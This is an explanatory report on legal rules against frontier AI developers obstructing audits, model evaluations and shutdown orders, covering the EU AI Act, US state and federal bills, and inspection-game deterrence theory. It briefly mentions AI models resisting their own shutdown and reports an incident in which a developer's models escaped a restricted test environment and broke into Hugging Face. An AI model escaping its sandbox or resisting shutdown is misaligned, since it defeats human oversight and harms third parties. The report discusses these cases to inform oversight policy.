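# Rules Against AI Developers Resisting Audits, Shutdowns and External Review, and Whether the Threat of Intervention Disciplines Them

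## What counts as resisting oversight?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Their developers, the companies that train them, know far more about them than anyone else. Oversight is the attempt by outsiders to learn some of what the developers know and to act on it. These outsiders may be regulators, government testing institutes or private auditors, and their powers range from requesting a document to ordering a model offline. Nearly all of these powers require some cooperation from the developer, which holds the records and controls access to the model.

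For most of the industry's short history, developers' cooperation with oversight has been voluntary. Most outside assessments still rely on public information and products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). When developers give assessors more access, they usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence the timing, the scope and the publication of the results. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to replace these arrangements with legal duties. Some of the new texts require developers to let oversight proceed, and penalize obstruction separately from any underlying violation. Such a rule needs a definition of resistance, which depends on what the overseer is trying to do.

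### The ladder of oversight

The mildest step is an information request, in which the overseer sees only what the developer hands over. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it ask a developer for its technical documentation or anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline.

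In a model evaluation, the overseer tests the model itself. Article 92 allows the Commission to do this when the documents have not been enough, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger on the scale of the whole Union. Evaluators may work through an API, which customers' software uses to query the model, or go as far as examining the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

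An audit covers the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a model or an organisation, and "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true. They define an audit as a systematic process that can involve both, and it may include governance records, security practices and interviews with staff. Usage varies, and in *Public vs Private Bodies* Stein, Gandhi and colleagues also count exploratory evaluations and monitoring as audits. An audit does not imply suspicion. For example, an Illinois law that the governor signed on 6 July 2026 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). A developer may well find a routine audit easier to accept than a surprise evaluation, but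 the audit ranks higher on the ladder because it covers more.

The steps beyond an audit change what the developer may do. The overseer can issue a corrective order, which requires the developer to fix something, for example by adding a safeguard. It can also restrict who can get the model or withdraw it from the market. *Article 93* of the AI Act covers all of these steps. The Act's term is "request", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine.

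The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the Department of Homeland Security require large developers to maintain the technical ability to shut down their models. It also lists measures short of shutdown for the department to consider: slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. The bill's sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, has argued that the government currently has no options between inaction and a full shutdown, and that an emergency is a bad time to devise a procedure.

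An overseer does not have to take enforcement steps in order. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow it to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if the risk is urgent and there is a prima facie case that the developer has broken the law.

"Shutdown" can mean different things. An overseer can take a deployed model out of service, so that users lose access. This is reversible because the weights still exist, and the Kill Switch bill would require the developer to preserve them along with the model's usage data. An overseer can also stop a training run, before any customer has seen the model. The July 2026 version of another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, its deployment or its use inside the company, according to the *Section-by-Section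 Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Trahan has since revised the bill. Closing a company's operations altogether, as a regulator does when it revokes a broadcaster's licence, is harsher still, and neither bill provides for it.

Defiance is easier to detect when a developer has been ordered to switch off a public model, because users will notice at once if it keeps answering. Hardly anyone outside the company will know if a training run quietly continues after an order to stop.

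### The forms resistance takes

Drug regulators have had to define resistance in detail. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make medicines and medical devices. Under US law, a product counts as adulterated if the factory's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection or refuses entry, whatever the product's condition. Congress told the agency to explain what those verbs mean, and FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) does so with examples that inspectors have met or expect to meet. The guidance is not binding and was written for drug and device factories, but AI developers could resist oversight in most of the same ways.

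| Form | Example from FDA's guidance | Hypothetical AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Staff are plainly at work but do not answer the investigator's calls | The developer never issues the evaluators' login details |
| Delay | Managers leave the investigator in a conference room without the documents | Access arrives after the model's release |
| Narrowing the scope | The firm interrupts production so that the investigator cannot watch it | Evaluators may test the public product but not the stronger version that staff use |
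| Misleading answers | The firm falsely claims that it makes no drugs on the site | The developer submits test results from a different version of the model |
| Technical obstruction | The firm locks a spreadsheet so that the investigator cannot search or sort it | A cap on queries makes the tests too slow to finish |

Destroying records belongs on the list as well, and it may be the worst entry, since no later order can bring the evidence back.

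FDA's categories can overlap; its guidance lists the locked spreadsheet as a way of limiting access to records. An owner can also refuse an inspection passively, by failing to take the steps that would allow it. But FDA will consider a reasonable explanation for almost anything in the table, so an act that is an offence in one factory can be a sensible precaution in another.

The EU's access rules are similar. A developer must give evaluators access without undue delay and without technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission may also require the developer to turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do, since a company that can read the test questions in its logs can prepare the model for them.

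The discussion so far concerns companies. A model might also resist its own shutdown, which the Kill Switch bill would count as a reportable incident. Researchers use the term "corrigibility" for the opposite property, an agent's acceptance of correction. Whether that idea fits a company is a separate question.

### Contest and lobbying

The texts allow a developer to challenge an order it believes is mistaken. Under the Kill Switch bill, it could petition the Secretary of Homeland Security within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, it could ask for a fast hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. In the EU, a developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and under Article 101 the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

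Lobbying happens earlier, before the rule is final. The Commission invited public comments on its draft access rules from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). A developer that used those weeks to argue for narrower access was not resisting oversight, even if its argument was self-interested.

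In both cases somebody other than the developer makes the decision. A developer that resists decides for itself how much oversight to accept, usually without telling anyone. Some scholars define resistance more broadly. *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, by the Australian regulation scholar John Braithwaite, describes a business culture of "legal resistance" in which firms routinely litigate and hunt for loopholes. Lawsuits can wear a regulator down, but punishing firms for going to court would remove the main check on a regulator's mistakes. A better remedy is to decide what happens while the case is pending. Under the Kill Switch bill, a petition does not suspend the order, so a developer gains no time by filing one. However, a wrongly targeted developer stays offline until its challenge succeeds, and the petition fails if the Secretary has not ruled after five days.

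Some invented cases show where the line gets difficult.

*A developer withholds its weights.* A regulator orders a developer to give evaluators access to a model's weights. The developer refuses to send a copy, because anyone who stole it would have the whole model, and instead offers the evaluators a secured room on its own premises. In a close parallel, FDA guidance lets a factory keep an investigator out of a sterile area until the investigator has followed its documented gowning procedure. That precaution sets a condition on entry but does not prevent it. If the evaluators can run every test they need in the secured room, the developer has a good case, though it should ask the regulator to amend the order rather than change the terms itself. If the room provides only the ordinary customer interface, the developer has used security as an excuse to narrow the scope of the evaluation.

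*A developer answers late.* It had 30 days to produce its internal test records and took 45. The FDA accepts a delay when a firm has many records to compile, provided that the firm explains the delay and agrees its length with the agency. A developer that asked for two more weeks on day ten and delivered in batches has not resisted, but one that went silent has. Lateness also does more harm in AI than in most industries, because developers change their models constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so an answer that arrives on day 45 may describe a model no longer in use.

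A developer that gives evaluators everything they asked for, but asks a court to rule that they had no right to it, is contesting oversight, not resisting it. This is true even if the suit is aggressive and the developer loses. If the developer withheld access while suing, whether that counted as resistance would depend on whether the court had suspended the order to provide access.

### Deterrence and credible threats

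A rule against resistance is meant to work mostly on developers that never face a penalty under it. It does so through deterrence, which means preventing conduct by making its expected cost exceed its expected gain. Suppose a developer would earn $10 million by skipping a required test, and the fine for skipping it is $50 million. If the developer puts the chance of being caught and fined at one in ten, the expected fine is $5 million and skipping the test is still profitable. At one in three, the expected fine is about $17 million and skipping the test is no longer profitable. Resistance, such as keeping evaluators away from test records, weakens deterrence by making a fine less likely without changing its size.

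The Kill Switch bill would set separate maximum penalties of $2 million a day for a developer without a working off switch and $20 million a day for one that defies a shutdown order, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Not every company calculates like this. Braithwaite assumes that most firms obey the law most of the time simply because it is the law, and that the same executives can be law-abiding at one moment and profit-maximising at another. The threat of intervention is meant for the times when they are maximising profit.

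The threat of intervention has to be credible, meaning that the developer believes the overseer will carry it out if the condition is met. A bigger penalty does not guarantee this. John Braithwaite observed that some agencies' only effective power is to suspend or withdraw a licence, and that taking a television station off the air is so drastic that they can hardly ever do it. The firms know this, so the threat loses its force. His remedy was an "enforcement pyramid", in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves through warnings and fines towards closure, so that it always has a next step it could plausibly take. *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Valerie Braithwaite, 2007) applies the pyramid to tax authorities. It argues that taxpayers know the authority can use coercion, but that persuasion and education are generally enough to make them comply, provided the authority is legitimate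 and takes the democratic will of the people seriously.

If that is right, a strong regulator may take very few enforcement actions. In a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, John Braithwaite and colleagues found a cluster that had enormous powers but never or hardly ever used them, including the central bank and the broadcasting regulator. Braithwaite called them "Benign Big Guns". The study could not determine whether these agencies achieved their goals better than the others did. An agency may never act because its industry behaves well, or because the agency has given up on enforcement.

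### What "how often" can mean

The same uncertainty affects any attempt to judge rules against resistance by how often intervention happens (the frequency yardstick). Whether to use this yardstick or another is the central question about these rules. It is harder to answer than it seems, partly because "how often" can refer to several different counts.

The number of inspections can rise because a regulator has good reason to worry or because a legislature has scheduled audits, as Illinois has. It can fall because developers have earned some trust or because the agency has lost its staff.

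Another measure is the number of violations that inspections find. In *National Performance Measures Strategy*, his 1997 testimony to the US Environmental Protection Agency, Alexander Volokh pointed out that a rise may mean that inspectors are working harder, that companies are behaving worse, or that inspectors have turned to the easiest cases. The count falls when compliance improves, which makes a successful agency look idle, but it also falls when companies successfully conceal violations.

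The number of corrective orders is also hard to interpret. Under the AI Act, a developer can offer commitments during talks with the Commission. The Commission may then make them binding and close the matter, so a serious problem can end without a corrective order. An order may also be missing because the regulator was too timid to issue one.

A rule against resistance makes these counts even harder to interpret. If the rule works, developers hide less, so inspectors find more of their violations. But developers may also commit fewer violations because they expect to be caught. The total found could therefore rise or fall in the first years.

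Malcolm Sparrow (2010), in *Puzzles of measurement*, holds that agencies whose job is to reduce harm should show how much harm they have reduced. This is hard to do for frontier AI because some of the harms legislators have in mind are catastrophes that have not happened, and a year without one is weak evidence that the rules prevented it.

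## What does the law require, and what does refusal cost?

The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission of those models, and assess and reduce the dangers. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalize anyone for ignoring them until a year later.

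In the year between, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, relied on talks with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's preferred first tool, with formal powers reserved for cases in which talks are not enough. A regulator at the bottom of Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid would behave the same way. Under the Act, the Office "may" open a structured dialogue before each formal step, but it does not have to.

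### From a question to a withdrawal

When the European Commission requests information under Article 91 of the AI Act, it must warn the developer about the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer must then supply the information. Its lawyers may send the reply, but the company remains responsible for any mistakes in it. The Act's scientific panel can also prompt a request if it needs information for its own work. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

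Insufficient answers to questions under Article 91 can prompt the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a developer's model under Article 92. An alert from the scientific panel can also prompt an evaluation. Before any evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

Article 93 lets the European Commission impose three kinds of measure, each under different conditions. It can tell a developer to comply with its general duties, such as keeping documentation and appointing an EU representative. It can require the developer to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the only condition is that the measure be necessary and appropriate.

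The second kind of measure, an order to add safeguards, depends on a finding from an evaluation, so a developer that keeps evaluators out also prevents the order. The Commission would then have to choose between fining the developer for the refusal and imposing a restriction or withdrawal, which is a much bigger step and harder to justify with little evidence. If refusing access carried no penalty, a developer could freely block orders to add safeguards.

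### What evaluators can demand

Article 92 provides for access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which leaves much open to dispute. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, in force since 10 August 2026, settles some of this by requiring any European Commission decision demanding access to specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. The access may cover the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it, which ordinary customers can rarely do.

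The access that the Commission can demand "may include but is not limited to" everything the developer's own employees have. But it must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not demand the model's weights for a test that needs only a chat window.

The regulation also covers some less obvious forms of obstruction. The Commission may set minimum speeds and volumes for the connection, which would rule out a query cap that makes the tests too slow to finish. These minimums add to the general ban on constraints that materially impede an evaluation, and to the power to have the developer switch off logging. If a developer sends a file that does not open or is unusable, the Commission treats it as never received, but it must tell the sender and allow time to fix the problem. A developer that needs longer can request an extension, with reasons, before the deadline passes. The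 Commission then considers whether the extra time would harm the investigation.

Developers have a legitimate worry about who examines their most valuable asset. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, and it must consider whether an expert has had contracts with the developer or any of its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain security protocols. A developer may object in writing that an expert lacks the required independence or expertise, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves this. Nothing in the regulation suspends the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection.

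### The price of refusing a model evaluation

Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies if the developer

- breaks one of the Act's substantive rules,
- ignores a request for information, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly,
- fails to carry out a measure under Article 93, or
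- does not give evaluators access to the model.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the fixed sum of €15 million is higher than the percentage-based maximum, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could in principle be fined 15% of its turnover.

A developer can therefore owe a fine for refusing access to a model that complies with every other rule. But the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Intent or negligence should usually be easier to show for a missed deadline than for a flawed risk assessment, where experts may disagree about what a careful company would have done.

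Offences with the same cap can still draw different fines. The Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the offence, take account of any commitments the developer has made, and keep the fine proportionate. It may well treat failing to answer a request for information as less grave than providing a dangerous model. Article 101 leaves open whether a developer that broke a rule and then hid the evidence could be fined up to the cap for each offence. If the two offences share one cap, a developer already facing the maximum for a breach would risk no additional fine by obstructing the investigation.

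A developer would have to stall for years to escape a fine. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose one, and for a continuing offence the period starts only when the conduct stops. Each request for information, request for access or invitation to a dialogue restarts the five years. The outer limit is ten years, plus any time the case spends before the Court of Justice. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

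Under the final regulation, developers have the right to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and get at least 21 days to do so. The draft set the minimum at 14 days, as Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence, and the Commission may disregard anything that arrives late. The developer receives the documents cited against it, with business secrets removed. A limited number of its outside lawyers and technical experts can see more of the file, without redactions, if they agree not to share it with their client.

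The regulation gives companies a right to be heard about fines, but it does not mention a comparable hearing for the interim measures that can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. For a company about to launch a model, a few weeks' delay might well hurt more than a fine years later.

### Models and the products built on them

The EU's AI Act treats a chatbot as an "AI system", which is legally separate from the model it runs on. The AI Office supervises both when the same company makes them, and it also supervises AI systems in the very large platforms and search engines covered by the EU's Digital Services Act. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act gave the Office much stronger investigative powers over these systems than it has over models.

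Officials investigating a product may enter the company's business premises in the EU, copy its records, seal rooms and question staff. If the company obstructs the inspection, national authorities must help the officials and can call in the police, according to the amended text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. The Office can also order the company to preserve data and documents so that records don't disappear. Articles 91 to 93 don't include any of these powers.

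The penalties differ too. *Article 75c* allows daily payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover, until it submits to an investigation, answers an order for information or lets inspectors in. For the company with €20 billion in turnover, that is about €2.7 million a day. At that rate, the payments would take 219 days to reach the €600 million fine that Article 101 allows for a model, so they are not especially harsh at first, but the total rises with each further day of refusal. For a model, the Commission takes duration into account when it sets the fine but cannot exceed the cap. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in passing, but its operative paragraph gives the Commission only a power to fine.

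| | General-purpose models | Products supervised by the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The developer must answer | The company may decline a "simple" request but must answer one made by decision |
| Entry to premises | No express power | Yes, for premises in the EU |
| Misleading answer | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| Continued refusal | A fine under the same cap | Daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover |

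Oddly, this means the Commission can search an office for papers about a chatbot but has to ask for papers about the model that runs it. Misleading answers do at least carry the heavier penalty when they concern models, which makes sense if the Commission learns about models mainly by asking questions.

### The first requests

The Commission used Article 91 within weeks of gaining the power. On 1 September, it confirmed that it had sent questions to more than 30 companies, but did not name them. A spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

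The letters were probably sent on 24 August. That date appears in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, and in *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026). Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that companies in the US, Europe and Asia had been sent the letters. The later date may have come from a LinkedIn post about enforcement by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology, on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

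Mätzler also reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for products, that phrase means that the company doesn't have to reply, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. A developer might reasonably wonder whether it could ignore the letter.

A developer could not decline a request for information under Article 91. The option to decline is in Article 75a and covers only AI systems. Under Article 91 the developer "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 makes failure to do so an offence. Mondaq draws the same line between products and models. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen had also announced in advance that requests for information would "become mandatory" in August 2026. A developer that ignored its letter could argue that the title misled it and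 that it was therefore neither deliberate nor negligent. This defence would be weak, because Article 91 requires the request to spell out the fines. The Commission would still do well to change the title.

According to Mondaq, there were two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. If this is right, the regulator sent the second group formal letters partly because they had stayed out of those dialogues, which is a small example of a regulator escalating when a gentler approach fails.

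The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again, according to a report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The incidents included one in July in which OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share models. An open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to follow the questions with stronger enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

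The Hugging Face case also shows a limit to these powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes a New York Times article, which found that it was unclear how the Act could be enforced over the break-in because the Act generally exempts testing that a developer does before releasing a model. A duty to cooperate with the Commission is of limited use if the rules the Commission is checking don't cover the developer's conduct.

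### State laws in the US

American states have mostly required developers to publish and report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

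SB 53 does not authorize any official to test a model or order it offline, so a developer has no such test or order to refuse. Its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is the closest it comes to a rule against resistance. It also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which gives the state a source of information the company does not control. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, whether the developer lied, failed to report an incident or did not follow its own framework.

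New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but has a shorter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York relies on developers' disclosures and has nothing comparable to the Commission's power to demand access to a model or have it withdrawn.

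Illinois's audits will add the missing outside check starting in 2028. But the developer hires the auditor, who has less leverage than an inspector if the developer withholds something. The audit's effectiveness will then depend largely on whether the auditor records that something was withheld and whether the state acts on it.

### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

The main proposals in Congress go much further than state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by 4 December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

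The two bills differ in when the developer needs the government's cooperation. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would have to rely heavily on the power to block a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Under that system, a developer that withholds evidence should have no approved model to sell, even before any fine. In the EU, a model can stay on sale while the Commission pursues its developer for withholding information, unless the Commission also restricts the model. But the MONITOR Act's approval requirement covers only release, and a company can gain a great deal from using a model internally.

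The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They might notice an undisclosed training run or a missing test result that a written request would not reveal. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

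Among federal bills, the AI Kill Switch Act still has the clearest penalty for open defiance, a maximum of $20 million a day. At that rate, a month of defiance would cost $600 million, about as much as the EU's maximum fine for the company with €20 billion in turnover, and the total would keep rising. The bill's maximum penalty for lacking a working off switch is a tenth of its maximum for defiance, so a company would pay less for being unable to shut a model down than for refusing to.

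The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 has no penalties. Any consequences for a developer that falls short of it would have to come from elsewhere, such as a state attorney general, the loss of government business, or a Congress more willing to pass one of the bills.

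## How can a threat work without being carried out?

The standard account of how fines deter comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in some other way. He meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as murder. In his view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but have different things to gain and lose.

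For a company that cares only about its average profit, the condition is simple. Let g be the gain from a violation, F the penalty, and p the chance of an inspection, which we can assume for now always discovers the violation. Breaking the rule pays when

g > p × F

If a developer would gain $10 million by skipping a safety test but be fined $100 million if inspected, skipping the test loses money on average whenever the chance of an inspection is above 10%. The developer therefore runs the test, and the regulator doesn't have to impose the fine.

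Halving p and doubling F makes no difference to this developer, but Becker pointed out that it saves public money, because catching offenders takes police, judges and juries, while a fine only moves money from one party to another. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous penalty. Becker did not think most criminals were indifferent to risk. People who like taking risks respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and he read the American crime figures of his day as a sign that many offenders were like this. He also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is very large.

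### A threat has to be believed

Becker assumes that society chooses a probability of punishment and sticks to it. But inspections cost money, so a regulator has a reason to skip them when its industry is behaving well. The economist Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining and nuclear strategy centred on what makes a threat credible when carrying it out would also hurt whoever made it. His remedy was commitment, which means visibly giving up the option of backing down. For example, an army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, so the enemy has to believe that it will fight.

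A legislature can similarly bind a regulator by making inspections compulsory. Illinois did this by requiring annual audits of large frontier developers. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission "may" evaluate a model but never has to. Whether that difference matters depends on what a regulator does when it isn't required to inspect, which is the subject of a branch of mathematics that grew out of arms control in the 1960s.

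### The inspection game

In the simplest inspection game, a developer decides whether to violate a rule, and a regulator decides whether to pay for an inspection. Neither sees the other's choice in advance. Suppose that an inspection costs the regulator $1 million (c) and that catching a violation averts $20 million of harm to the public (d). With the same gain and fine as before, the results in millions of dollars are:

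| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator inspects | Regulator −1, developer 0 | Regulator −1, developer −90 |
| Regulator does not inspect | Regulator 0, developer 0 | Regulator −20, developer +10 |

No fixed pair of choices by the regulator and the developer is stable. If the regulator always inspects, the developer complies. The regulator is then wasting money on inspections, so it stops. The developer then starts to violate the rules, and the regulator has to start inspecting again.

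The only stable outcome is one in which both sides are unpredictable, and each acts just often enough to leave the other with no reason to change. The developer is indifferent when the expected fine equals the gain:

p × F = g, so p = g/F = 10/100 = 10%

The regulator is indifferent when the harm it expects to avert equals the cost of looking. If q is the share of occasions on which the developer violates, then:

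q × d = c, so q = c/d = 1/20 = 5%

The regulator therefore inspects 10% of the time and the developer violates 5% of the time. An inspection coincides with a violation 0.5% of the time, or one time in 200. The 5% could describe a single company that violates at random, or a group of companies in which 5% violate and the rest comply.

The fine appears only in the formula for the inspection rate. If the legislature doubles it to $200 million, the regulator needs to inspect only 5% of the time to keep the developer indifferent. The violation rate stays at 5% because it depends on the regulator's costs and benefits, which haven't changed. The regulator now finds a violation on only 0.25% of occasions. On average, it saves $50,000 per occasion on inspections but fails to avert an additional $50,000 of harm.

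### Do bigger penalties reduce violations?

The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result famous in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), using the example of speeding. Police respond to how drivers behave, so a driver who slows down because the fine has gone up is mistaken if he treats the police as a risk with fixed odds, like the weather. Tsebelis called this mistake the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint.

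Tsebelis accepted that a higher fine may reduce speeding at first. The police then notice that they are catching fewer people and move on to other work, and drivers gradually speed up again. He argued that rewards for good behaviour fail in the same way, and that the same reasoning applies to regulated industries and their agencies. On this argument, the way to reduce violations is to change the agency's payoffs. In the example, halving the cost of an inspection halves the violation rate to 2.5%, with no change in the fine. This is a good argument for access rules that lower the cost of evaluations. Obstruction would raise that cost and lead to more violations.

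His conclusion is too strong because it applies only when the fine is already bigger than the gain. A developer that gains $10 million and faces a fine of $8 million will violate every time, even if it is certain to be caught. Raising the fine from $8 million to $100 million would cut violations from 100% to 5% in the example. This could easily matter for AI. If a company with €20 billion in turnover stood to gain €1 billion from launching a model early, its maximum EU fine of €600 million would not deter it, however often it was inspected, but a higher cap might.

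The evidence about real offenders is also mixed. Tsebelis cited, as indirect support for his argument, a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that research had not rigorously confirmed that punishment deters crime. But a failure to confirm an effect is weak evidence that there is none, and Becker had cited two studies of seven serious crimes in which harsher punishment was associated with fewer offences. Comparisons between places are hard to interpret because, as Tsebelis noted, a rise in crime can lead to harsher sentences, just as sentences can affect crime.

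Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the penalty. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes experiments by Heiko Rauhut, published in 2009 and 2015, and by Nosenzo and co-authors. Higher punishment led to less inspection, as Tsebelis predicted, but offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts. This isn't very surprising, because in the stable outcome the developer does equally well by violating or complying, so it has no reason of its own to violate exactly 5% of the time. A person who sees the fine double is likely to become more careful, even though in the theory the violation rate depends on the inspector's budget and not on the fine.

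Adding players can change the result again, and not always for the better. Spengler (2014) modelled an inspector facing two possible partners in corruption, a client and an official, and found that a higher penalty for the client could make corruption more likely. A developer that hires its own auditor is in a loosely similar position, since both might prefer a clean report. Rewarding the inspector can also backfire. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2004 article in which the economist Luciano Andreozzi found that paying police officers for results may increase crime.

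### Committing to inspect

The most important objection is to Tsebelis's assumption that the police would inspect less when violations fell. He argued that the outcome would be the same even if they chose their inspection rate first, because any rate high enough to stop violations would leave them wanting to inspect less. But if they have really committed to that rate, they can't lower it.

Game theorists call this case "inspector leadership". The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the inspector as a leader who announces a strategy and is bound by it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), which builds on Michael Maschler's work on arms control in the 1960s, proves that if the inspector commits to the same rate as before, 10% in the example, the other side now complies with certainty. At exactly 10% the developer is still indifferent between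 complying and violating, but the regulator can make compliance the better choice by inspecting very slightly more.

The table compares a regulator that commits to 11% with three that do not. The last column shows the cost of inspections plus the harm the regulator fails to prevent, averaged over all occasions.

| Regulator | Inspections | Violations | Violations found | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
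| Free to choose each time, fine of $100 million | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | $1 million |
| Free to choose each time, fine of $200 million | 5% | 5% | 0.25% | $1 million |
| Committed to 11%, fine of $100 million | 11% | 0% | 0% | $110,000 |
| Never inspects | 0% | 100% | 0% | $20 million |

One extra inspection in every hundred occasions eliminates the violations if developers believe the regulator's promise to inspect. A regulator that never inspects also finds no violations, but only because it doesn't look. Commitment also makes Becker's point about fines hold. With a fine of $200 million, the regulator could inspect 6% of the time and still have full compliance, so the bigger fine now saves money.

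The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* observes that in real inspections, the inspected party acts legally in the vast majority of cases. But this can't show that regulators are committed, because it would also be true at a violation rate of 5%.

Keeping the promise to inspect is the hard part, because a committed regulator spends $1 million on each inspection and never finds anything, which will look like waste to whoever approves its budget. Von Stengel suggests the inspector could use a roulette wheel, or another random device whose odds others can verify, to decide when to inspect. This would prevent the inspector from quietly skipping inspections, provided somebody checks the wheel and the legislature keeps funding the inspections.

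Patience may work as well as a formal commitment. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, studied one long-serving inspector facing a changing population of short-sighted offenders. An inspector who thinks about the future does as well as one who can commit, presumably because they can see that relaxing now will bring more crime later. This directly answers Tsebelis, whose police relax every time. The result is less reassuring for AI, because there are only a few frontier developers, they have excellent lawyers, and they can watch a regulator for years to see whether it follows through on its threats.

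A timetable is another substitute. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies an overseer who wants a company to stay compliant and report its own lapses, but who can't commit to random inspections. The best arrangement it finds is a regular cycle of inspections that pauses while the company admits to a problem and pays fines for it. Outsiders can easily tell when an overseer misses a scheduled inspection, but they can't tell from one month without inspections that it has stopped inspecting at random. The paper still finds that an overseer who could commit to random inspections would do better.

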